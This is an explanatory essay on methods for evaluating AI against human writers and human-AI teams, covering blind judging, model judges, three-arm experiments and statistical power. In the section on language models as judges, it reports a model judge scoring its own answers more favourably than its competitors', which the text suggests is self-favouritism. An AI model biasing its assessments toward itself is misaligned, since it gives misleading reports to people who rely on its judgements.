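Marco and his co-authors argue that readers want different things. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in mood. For each reader, they trained a simple statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and checked which features most affected its predictions. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly members of the public, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and rich vocabulary, and the other, mostly experts, to variety of themes, rhythm and shifts in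 feeling. The software had no information about who was an expert, so the split is unlikely to come from the researchers' assumptions about the two groups.

The table can't show how much of the conflict comes from the readers, because the business students compared AI with average writers while the critics compared it with accomplished professionals. Perhaps the business students would also have preferred Pron to GPT-4.

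Chakrabarty's experiment is better evidence on this point because both groups read the same passages. When judging quality, trained writers preferred the AI's writing 27% of the time and general readers preferred it 57% of the time, a difference of 30 percentage points that must come from the readers. Changing the text mattered just as much, since fine-tuning the AI raised the trained writers' preference for its writing from 27% to 58%.

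Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the two groups in that experiment also gave different reasons. General readers mostly wrote about flow, clarity and whether a passage was "easier to follow", while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and what particular images or sentence structures contributed.

One way to understand general readers' preference for AI text is as a valid measure of appeal. A publisher wants to know what people will enjoy, and Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that college-educated readers are closer to the book-buying public than graduates of writing programmes are. On this view, experts have a specialised taste, formed partly by their training, which should not overrule everyone else's. Marco and colleagues likewise treat differences between readers as meaningful and doubt that a universal standard of good writing exists.

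Readers' preferences in side-by-side tests can also be a poor measure of quality. General readers barely agreed on which passage was better written, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. The low agreement could reflect varied tastes, as the researchers expected, or hurried reading. A reader may also enjoy a page of familiar phrases but be bored by a whole book of them, and a test with short passages would miss this.

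The case for experts is stronger when a text can be wrong in ways that a non-expert wouldn't notice. Someone who prefers the smoother of two translations of a news article would probably change their mind on learning that it had renamed a festival after a snake. An insurance customer might prefer a model's friendly letter about a refused claim to a drier one from the staff, but not if they knew it gave the wrong deadline for an appeal. The insurer needs customers to judge which letter is clearer and claims specialists to check which is correct. Expert judgments of fiction often can't be settled this way, because there is no hidden fact to check.

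### Hiding the author

All the judgements in Chakrabarty's study were blind, and the researchers say they can't tell whether readers would still prefer the AI passages if they knew AI had written them. The answer matters legally because one proposal they discuss would let AI companies train on copyrighted books if they clearly label the output. That would protect human authors only if the label put readers off. Even then, some of those readers might still choose the AI text if it were much cheaper.

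To measure the effect of a label, evaluators can give the same text to different readers, tell some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, and compare the scores. If a letter averages 7.0 out of 10 when readers think a person wrote it and 6.4 when they think an AI did, the AI label lowers its score by 0.6 points. With an effect that large, a test with accurate labels would show letters written by staff ahead by 0.3 points even if the AI's letters were really 0.3 points better. Because some labels must be false, the evaluators should tell readers the truth afterwards.

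People seem to treat AI work differently when they know an AI produced it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research in which office workers gave an AI less credit than a human partner for equivalent contributions to a piece of writing. A judge could easily confuse credit with quality. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of their expert writers after telling them that they had sometimes preferred AI text. Several began to question their criteria, and some moved towards defining good writing by the author's process and intentions. A judge who adopts that definition before reading can reject an AI text without finding anything wrong with the words.

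A blind test, which hides the author from the judges, is right for measuring the text itself. If the insurance company will have to tell customers that an AI wrote their letter, it should also test the letter with that notice attached, because it needs to know whether customers trust the letter when they see the notice.

Judges may still be able to identify AI text after the names are removed, because it often has recognisable features such as stock phrases. In Chakrabarty's study, Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, 3% of those from fine-tuned models and none of the human ones. When the models had not been fine-tuned, the trained writers were less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written. This pattern was much weaker among general readers.

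The trained writers may have recognised the AI text and marked it down, or they may have disliked its clichés, which would be a fair literary judgement whoever had written them. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's AI-detection scores and the writers' choices before fine-tuning, and for almost none of it afterwards. The study can't fully separate the two explanations. Evaluators can check for recognition by asking judges, after they have chosen, which text they think came from an AI and how sure they are. If judges guess right about half the time, the blinding worked. If they usually guess right, evaluators can see whether the judges who guessed wrong still preferred the human text.

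Evaluators can safely remove some clues to a text's source, such as differences in font or a chatbot's opening pleasantries, if those would not be in the final product. But editing out clichés would change the quality that the judges are supposed to assess. Large differences in length are harder to deal with, though setting the same word limit for people and models avoids most of the problem.

### Language models as judges

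Human judges are expensive, so many evaluators now use a language model instead. It can judge thousands of texts overnight, but evaluators first need to check its judgments against human ones.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on 236 questions about language and literature. One asks what "Drop the lore man" means in a conversation where it could be a request either to tell a story or to leave it out. Experts wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each, and six of them marked answers from 17 language models, giving each answer 0, 1 or 2. Two model judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the small Qwen3 14B, marked models' answers to reworded versions of 222 of the questions.

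The people and Sol ranked the 17 models almost identically, agreeing on which model was better in 97% of pairs. Sol was stricter, awarding an average of 33.4% of the available marks compared with the people's 39.7%. In about a fifth of cases, their scores for the same model on the same question differed by at least one point out of two. But they marked different sets of answers, so the study doesn't show how often they would have given the same answer the same mark.

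Sol was also one of the 17 models, and it ranked itself second where the people had ranked it third.

| Model | Marks from people | Marks from Sol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% | 62.0% | −10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% | 52.9% | −11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 56.0% | −3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.1% | 41.6% | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1% | 38.1% | −11.0 |

Sol scored the four other leading models about 10 to 12 points lower than people did, but scored itself only 4 points lower. This looks like favouritism, and Foster and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found models preferred their own answers. Sol may also have coped better than the others with the reworded questions.

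Sol and Qwen marked the same answers and gave identical marks to 66.5% of them. When they disagreed, Qwen was usually more generous. One question describes a man in a bright shirt who gives a friend a gardener's phone number. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. A "number" can also be an eye-catching piece of clothing. One model answered that the man had bought a vinyl record and was quoting the track number of a song about a gardener. Qwen gave this invented explanation full marks and Sol gave it none. Foster and colleagues suggest that Qwen may not have understood the material well enough to mark it.

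Good agreement about how to rank models doesn't make a judge suitable for comparing models with people. Suppose three models deserve scores of 70, 60 and 50 and a human writer deserves 65, but a judge adds 10 points to anything a model wrote. The judge still ranks the three models correctly, but the human writer falls from second place to third. LALA can't reveal a bias like this because its judges marked only models' answers.

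*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a model judge that ranked the systems and human translators in the latest WMT contest. Human translators who corrected a machine's draft had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those who started from scratch averaged 13.3, around the middle of the table. Correcting a draft may produce better translations. Or the judge may rank translations higher when they follow the structure of the original closely, as corrected machine output tends to, than when they are freer, like those written from scratch. The researchers say that only human judgements can distinguish between these explanations.

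The 2025 contest gave clearer evidence that automatic scores can differ from human judgments of translation. Kocmi and colleagues report that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it well below the best systems. WMT (2026) then planned to have people evaluate almost every system, rather than use automatic scores to decide which ones to drop.

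Automatic judges can also miss mistakes that any reader of the language would see at once. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, generated several translations of each of 3,277 documents and used automatic quality scores to pick the best. In about 145 cases, the chosen translation was in the wrong language. Many of these were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh or Belarusian.

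Zouhar and colleagues point out a more general weakness. A model that can't infer that the nurses in the Czech example are men may also miss the error when it grades another model's translation. They address this by giving the judge a specific rule for each item, such as "the word for nurse should not be feminine". The judge can then check for that error even if it couldn't have produced the right translation itself. But someone has to write the rules, which cover only the mistakes that person expected.

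The insurance company could still use a model judge for most of its letters if it had people check a random sample. Suppose it has 1,000 pairs of letters, each with one written by staff and one by the model, and the judge picks the model's letter in 62% of them. The company asks claims specialists to choose between the letters in 200 randomly selected pairs, without knowing who wrote which. On those 200, the specialists pick the model's letter 50% of the time and the judge picks it 60% of the time. The judge therefore picks the model's letter about 10 points too often, and a better estimate of how often specialists would pick it across all 1,000 pairs is 52%. The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 200 pairs, and the company would need a new one if it changed the judge or the model that writes the letters.

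## Measuring what people do with AI assistance

So far, the people and the models have worked separately. At the insurance company, staff would more likely write refusal letters with the model's help, and scores for each working alone can't show how good those letters will be.

### Three study arms

An evaluator can find out with an experiment that has three study arms, the groups being compared: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. All three get the same tasks, chance decides which people get the model, and the same blinded judges mark everything. Call the average scores *H* for people alone, *M* for the model alone and *T* for the two together. Then

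augmentation = *T* − *H*

synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *M*),

where max(*H*, *M*) is the higher of the two separate scores. Suppose staff alone score 60 out of 100, the model alone scores 80, and staff with the model score 72. Augmentation is 72 − 60 = +12, and synergy is 72 − 80 = −8. The model helped the staff, but the company would get better letters by sending out the model's own. Synergy can never be higher than augmentation, because the better of the two separate scores is at least *H*.

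With any arm missing, the same experiment could lead the company to a wrong conclusion.

| Missing arm | What the company sees | What it might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Staff improve from 60 to 72 | Staff with the model write the best letters available |
| People alone | Staff with the model score 72, the model 80 | The model makes no difference to staff, or holds them back |
| People with AI | Staff score 60, the model 80 | Staff who get the model will score at least 80 |

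Two arms are sometimes enough. If a member of staff must decide on every letter, the company can't use the model alone, so it only needs to measure augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, make the same point about work that can't be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons. A test of synergy is needed to check whether the combination beats both humans alone and AI alone, which they say people usually assume when they talk about the potential of combining the two.

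### What the control group may use

People in the people-alone arm, which is the control group, should normally work without the new model but keep their usual tools. Suppose staff score 50 with no tools, 58 with the search engine they use every day and 60 with the model. If the evaluator takes the search engine away from the control group, the model appears to add 10 points, but staff who switched from the search engine to the model at work would gain only 2.

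If those everyday tools already include a chatbot, an evaluator who also wants to know what AI adds to unaided work needs another arm in which people have no access to AI.

### Professional writing in 2023

An early experiment shows how much a comparison with AI alone can add. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and human resources staff, for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated editing program, so that both groups had the same interruption. Experienced people in the same occupations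 graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written them.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. The ChatGPT group's marks were 0.45 standard deviations higher.

These figures understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because some people did not follow their group assignment. About 80% of the ChatGPT group used it, but so did 10% to 20% of the control group, so access changed whether only 60% to 70% of participants used it. If access did not affect the other participants' marks, the average gain for those it did affect was between 0.45/0.7 = 0.64 and 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 standard deviations.

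The participants added little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting its first answer unedited. Those who said they had edited were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and people who spent longer on it got no higher marks. Noy and Zhang also gave the markers some raw ChatGPT answers, which amounted to an AI-alone arm. Participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than those raw answers. Augmentation was clearly positive, but there was no sign of synergy in quality. (Time is a separate outcome, and a later section covers how OpenAI's GDPval models savings of time and money.)

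Marks for assisted text were also a weaker guide to how well people write unaided. In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41. In the ChatGPT group the correlation was 0.14, mainly because weaker writers gained more. An employer who let job applicants use ChatGPT on a writing test would learn little about how they write without it.

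GPT-3.5 is long outdated, so the sizes of these effects are now only of historical interest. The tasks also suited the model because they needed clear, fairly generic prose and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Letters about real insurance claims require both, so staff have more to contribute and to check.

### Averages across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They combined different kinds of score using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. Their October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers almost entirely different studies.

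| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. In both analyses, though, people with AI did worse on average than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

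The update also shows that researchers often leave out the AI-alone arm. It has 1,955 results on augmentation, from 451 experiments, but only 171 on synergy, from 54 experiments. The two averages therefore describe different sets of experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't.

Part of the negative synergy may come from how it is calculated. The baseline is the higher of *H* and *M* in the experiment, and chance is more likely to have inflated the higher of two uncertain scores. If people and the model are equally good and each average comes from 50 independent results, the higher average will overstate their true ability by about 0.08 standard deviations. This bias is too small to explain an average synergy of −0.35, and it shrinks when one side is clearly better.

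In the 2024 analysis, the result most relevant to writing is for creating content. Synergy averaged +0.19 when people had to produce something open-ended and −0.27 when they had to choose between fixed options, a statistically significant difference. The +0.19 does not prove that people and AI write better together. It could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, and it rests on only 34 of the 370 results. It also covers any open-ended response, including images. The update's main text gives no separate synergy figure for creation tasks, though it reports that people alone and AI alone performed about equally well on them.

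In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone, averaging +0.46 when people did and −0.54 when the AI did. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, both with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
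| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel figures fit this explanation. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, both will be right on 0.55 × 0.73 = 40% of reviews, and they will disagree on 48%. To reach 69% overall, people must settle about 60% of those disagreements correctly. If they had sided with the AI every time, they would have settled 69% of the disagreements correctly and scored 73% overall.

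In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision. Someone who is better than the AI can ignore its bad advice and lose little, but someone who is worse has to defer to the AI to match its performance, and often doesn't. Dividing the work might avoid this problem. The insurance company could have the model write the standard paragraphs while staff decide the claim and explain the reason. In the update, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the task showed more synergy. This finding is tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

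The update's overall figures have weaknesses too. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. Augmentation was larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when journals reject small studies with disappointing results, so 0.53 may be too high. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of which will have tested models that companies have since replaced.

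### The public and medical questions

An experiment on medical advice had all three arms and a realistic control group. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of a health problem and asked them to imagine it was their own. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each discussed the problem with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the National Health Service's.

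Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without seeing the intended answers. The researchers used the doctors' answers as the answer key, and also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
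| People with a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | Significantly more often than people with a model | About as often as people with a model |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model, a difference of roughly 13 percentage points. Augmentation on that question was therefore about −13 points, and synergy was below −60 points. Testing the models alone would not have revealed either problem. If the control group had not been allowed to look anything up, the models might have seemed helpful.

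Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where correct answers were lost. Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, they named one only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answer at most 34.5% of the time. So some correct answers were lost when people described the problem, and more were lost when they decided what to take from the replies.

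A close reading of 30 conversations supports this account. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant supplied more later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

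*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls what is missing before a patient's problem becomes a well-formed medical question the "preformulation gap", and notes that doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study it cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Testing a model on a complete, tidy case description leaves out the history-taking.

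The comparison may exaggerate the gap in ability. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favored longer answers. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They also received a flat £2.25 and were not ill, so they had less reason to persist than a worried patient. The three models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help real users or just widen the gap.

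### Choosing the best of many outputs

When a person and a model produce a text together, the finished version rarely shows who did what. For example, the person may have asked for twenty versions and kept one. An evaluator who labels that version "AI-generated" credits the model with the person's choice.

Köbis and Mossink (2020) measured the effect of choosing among a model's outputs in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, the opening lines of poems by professional poets and had it continue them several times. The researchers picked the best continuation in one condition and took one at random in the other. Readers then saw ten pairs, each with a human poem and a GPT-2 poem.

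| | Random GPT-2 poem | GPT-2 poem picked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which readers identified the human poem | 6.55 of 10 | 5.37 of 10 |
| Pairs in which readers preferred the human poem | 6.69 of 10 | 6.23 of 10 |

Guessing would give an average of 5 correct answers out of 10. When the AI poems were chosen at random, readers could tell them from human poems fairly often. When people picked the poems from the same model's output, readers did not do significantly better than guessing, although they could earn money for correct answers. Picking had a smaller effect on preference, and readers still favoured the professional poets. Newer models can fool many non-expert readers without this selection, but people still choose among their outputs.

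People can get better letters from a model by generating several and choosing the best. Suppose the quality of a model's letters is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 8. The best of ten letters is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so someone who always recognised it would send letters averaging 60 + 1.54 × 8 = 72.3. Real people judge letters less reliably. If their opinion of a letter has a correlation of 0.5 with its true quality, they get about half of that gain, and the letters they send average 66.2.

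Letters that a person picked from several AI outputs belong in the people-with-AI arm. The AI-alone arm should contain the model's first output, a random one, or one that software picked without human help. Evaluators should record how many versions the model produced and who chose between them, so that readers can check.

### How much editing adds

The amount of editing a person has done on an AI text is a poor guide to its value. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) paid people with relevant expertise to edit the abstracts of computer science papers for an imaginary conference. Some were the published human abstracts, and others were AI versions for the same papers. Half of the editors were told which kind they had. Other experts then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing the source.

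Editors who didn't know the source changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones. The reviewers' decisions showed no effect of who had written the original. But they were judging whether the edited abstract stayed faithful to the original, so their decisions don't show that the AI and human abstracts were equally well written.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, examined the keystrokes from 869 of those editing sessions and scored each abstract with 25 automatic measures of language. Before editing, the AI abstracts made it clearer who did what within a sentence, while the human ones connected ideas better across the whole text. Both differences remained after an average of about 300 edits per session. Edits tended to raise the scores of weak passages and lower those of strong ones. Some of that would happen by chance,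 since extreme scores tend to move towards the average after almost any change. Automatic measures may also miss improvements that a reader would notice, such as a corrected fact.

Knowing the source of an abstract also changed how editors revised it. When editors with at least a master's degree learned that an abstract came from AI, the share of their edits that reorganised the text fell by 16 percentage points, and the share that replaced one wording with another rose by 19. A study that hides the source of a draft may therefore mispredict how staff will use a tool they know is AI.

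### Incentives and similarity

People also use a model differently depending on what they are paid for. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two experiments with the same two-by-two design. Participants wrote either with GPT-5 mini or alone, and could earn a bonus for either originality or technical quality. In the first experiment, 200 people wrote short stories. In the second, 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera.

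Jo and Raghavan measured how similar the texts in each group were. Software turned each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content or style got similar lists. They compared every text with all the others in its group and averaged the results. They used seven kinds of embedding, because no single one captures everything that makes two texts alike.

On most of these measures, texts by people with access to the model were more alike than texts by people who worked alone. The model's first full drafts were even more alike, and many stories opened with a narrator waking up somewhere. Participants' own edits and further requests to the model removed much, but not all, of this similarity.

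Paying people for originality rather than quality made the camera pitches they wrote with the model more varied on six of the seven measures and reduced copying. In the typical pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the model when the bonus was for originality, compared with 87% when it was for quality. The stories showed a similar pattern, but it wasn't statistically significant. Even with the originality bonus, people using the model produced less varied texts than people writing alone, and the technical quality of their texts was slightly lower.

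Noy and Zhang had also varied their bonuses, offering some participants extra money for top marks, and found almost no difference in results. This is probably because ChatGPT's text already earned good marks, so the extra money gave people no reason to change it. An originality bonus, by contrast, rewards something the model does badly. This explanation is only plausible, since the experiments used different models and tasks, but it suggests that evaluators should pay participants for whatever the real job rewards.

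A judge who reads one text or one pair at a time cannot see how similar a whole set of texts is. Jo and Raghavan cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which reported that ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group more alike. Suppose a magazine receives 100 AI-assisted stories, each slightly better than the one its author would have written alone. If 40 of them begin with the narrator waking up in a strange room, the editor may end up with a worse issue, even if every blind pairwise comparison favours the assisted story.

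Whether similarity between texts matters depends on the kind of work. An insurance company should send much the same letter to all customers whose claims it refuses for the same reason. For fiction, advertising or research ideas, evaluators should compare whole collections of texts as well as single ones.

### Should evaluation centre on teams?

AI researchers usually treat a task as solved once a model working alone beats a human baseline. Some argue that evaluation should instead focus on how much people can achieve with AI.

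They argue that benchmarks influence what developers build. If developers win recognition for systems that do a task in place of a person, they will work on replacing people. Technologies that replace workers can lower wages and increase inequality, while those that make workers more productive can raise wages and create new kinds of work. On this view, researchers who measure only how AI performs alone push it towards replacing workers, without anyone having decided that this is better.

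The argument also covers abilities that solo tests neglect, such as asking a useful question or making clear when an answer is doubtful. A more accurate system can make a team worse if its mistakes become harder for people to predict. The medical experiment supports this part of the argument. In several scenarios, models scored above 80% on related exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered correctly.

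The economic part of the argument is less certain. Benchmarks influence research, but developers also respond to customers, and a company that wants to cut its wage bill will pay for a system that replaces staff regardless of what researchers measure. Better team benchmarks might make helpful systems easier to build without making them more profitable than systems that replace staff.

Testing human-AI teams is also slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, after newer models had appeared. People vary in skill and effort, so results are harder to reproduce. To limit the cost, supporters of team evaluation propose running cheap tests of every model on its own, then using simulated users while developers are improving a system, and testing with real people shortly before release.

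The middle stage, which uses simulated users, is doubtful. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did, and their results in each scenario showed no relationship to real participants' results. Developers who relied on such simulations could spend months fixing problems that real users don't have. Better simulations may be possible, but evaluators would have to check them against people before relying on them.

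Measuring models alone is still useful. Some systems work for hours without supervision, and their users need to know what happens when nobody steps in. Solo scores also help evaluators interpret team scores. If the score for staff using the model rises from 72 to 76 after an upgrade, the model may be better or the staff may have had more practice, and retesting the model alone would help separate the two. Evaluators also need solo scores to calculate synergy.

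Supporters of team evaluation accept most of this and want to keep solo tests, so the dispute is mainly about which results should count as progress and which studies should be funded. One trial they propose would use real software problems and four arms: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI taking turns. It would also test participants' unaided skills before and after. The basic three-arm design doesn't include those tests, so it wouldn't detect the decline if an employee scored 72 with the model but their unaided score had fallen from 60 to 50 after a year of using it.

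## Deciding whether a difference, or a tie, is real

If the insurance company repeated one of its tests next month, the scores would change a little even if its staff and the model were exactly as good as before. Chance affects a comparison in at least four ways:

- The test has one set of items, and another set might be easier.
- Different staff might have taken part.
- Different judges might have preferred different letters.
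- The model can answer the same question differently each time.

Before believing a gap, an evaluator has to check that it is larger than these accidents would usually produce.

### How precise a score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the draw and the score on the whole pool. When each answer is right or wrong, it is

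√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of items. If people get 90 of 100 items right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 84% to 96%. If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of intervals made like this would contain the true score.

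The number of items needed depends on the size of the gap. Suppose people would score 90% on the whole pool and a model 92%, and each side answers its own random set of items. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the gap is real. For that, they need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

items per side. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many items.

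With only 100 items per side, the chance of detecting the two-point gap is about 8%. The measured scores would have to differ by about 8 points for the result to be significant, so a small test that finds a significant difference will probably exaggerate it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends calculating power before running an evaluation, and says that evaluations with human judges probably need more judges and items than was usual in language research at the time.

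### Many ratings of few texts

These formulas assume that each answer is independent evidence. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of one model's score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about 10%, so evaluators need to measure the effect for each benchmark.

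Ratings of the same text overlap in the same way. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) re-examined the data behind Microsoft's 2018 claim of parity in translation. The human translations and the best-scoring version of the system each had 1,629 ratings, but these covered only 181 different translations from each, about nine ratings per translation. Only 92 of the 181 source sentences had originally been written in Chinese, and Graham and colleagues consider even the results for those uncertain because there were so few.

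Extra ratings of a sentence give a better estimate of how good that translation is, but no information about how the system handles other sentences. If any two ratings of the same text have a correlation of *r*, then *N* ratings in groups of *m* are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, the 1,629 ratings are worth 1,629 / 5, or about 326. With *r* = 1, they are worth 181.

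A small number of judges causes the same problem. Suppose five claims specialists each compare 200 pairs of letters and choose the model's letter 38%, 46%, 52%, 60% and 64% of the time, for an average of 52%. Treating the 1,000 choices as independent gives an interval of 49% to 55%. But the specialists clearly have different tastes, and the company wants to know what specialists in general would choose. An interval based on the spread of the five averages runs from 39% to 65%. Asking the same five people to judge another 1,000 pairs would barely narrow it, but recruiting ten more specialists would narrow it a lot.

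### Running the model more than once

Evaluators can reduce the variation between a model's runs by asking it each question several times and averaging the scores for each question. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Asking twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times halves it. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Four answers to each of 100 questions are still a sample of 100 questions, not 400.

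Miller advises against the alternative of lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. On a true-or-false question, a 60% chance of a right answer might then become 100%, and a 40% chance might become 0%. The answers stop varying, but the model's score depends more on which questions are in the test. The average score can also change. In one of Miller's examples, it rises from 67% to 75% although the model itself has not changed.

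### A small benchmark of research judgement

Several of these problems affect *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can recognise good proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by a model, and their scores determined which proposal in each of 92 pairs was labelled better. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

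Fable 5 scored 60% on 92 pairs, with an interval from about 50% to 70%, so it may be only slightly better than a coin toss. It also had the highest score of 19 models, which averaged 52%. If all 19 had guessed at random, independently of one another, the highest score would typically have been about 60% too. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill, though both figures are imprecise.

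The 77% is harder to interpret because no group of people took the test as the models did. Each label came from one researcher who was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale. To see whether other experts agreed, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first one. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team took each proposal's score from a different person and counted the higher-scoring one as preferred. Seven pairs produced only ties, which left 85 pairs.

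Baig and colleagues think this method slightly understates how often experts agree, since one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. But the benchmark favoured the human baseline by keeping the kinds of pairs on which researchers tended to agree. Across all levels of confidence, and before any discussion, they had agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% therefore doesn't measure how often experts agree about research proposals in general.

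The pairs also overlap, because they use only 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Baig and colleagues had 166 pairs before limiting each proposal to ten appearances, and different ways of choosing which pairs to drop gave human figures from 70% to 82%.

| | All pairs | Without the four most repeated proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 92 (85 for people) | 52 |
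| Best model | 60% | 62% |
| People | 77% | About 70% |
| Gap, with a rough 95% interval | 17 points (4 to 31) | 8 points (−10 to 26) |

The intervals in the table treat the pairs as independent. If the overlap increased the standard error of the 17-point gap by more than about 30%, that interval would include zero too. When one expert felt strongly about a pair, other experts probably agreed with that expert more often than the best model did. The size of the gap is very uncertain, and the test is too small to rank the leading models.

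People and Fable 5 might both judge proposals better with more time and information. In a comment on the LessWrong post about *TASTE*, a reader estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 apparently couldn't search the web.

### Why failing to find a difference isn't parity

Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined parity as "no statistically significant difference". Under that definition, a smaller test is more likely to find parity when a real difference exists. In the earlier example, an evaluator with 100 items per side would miss the two-point gap 92% of the time and report a tie. Graham and colleagues warn that low-powered tests can produce false claims of parity in this way.

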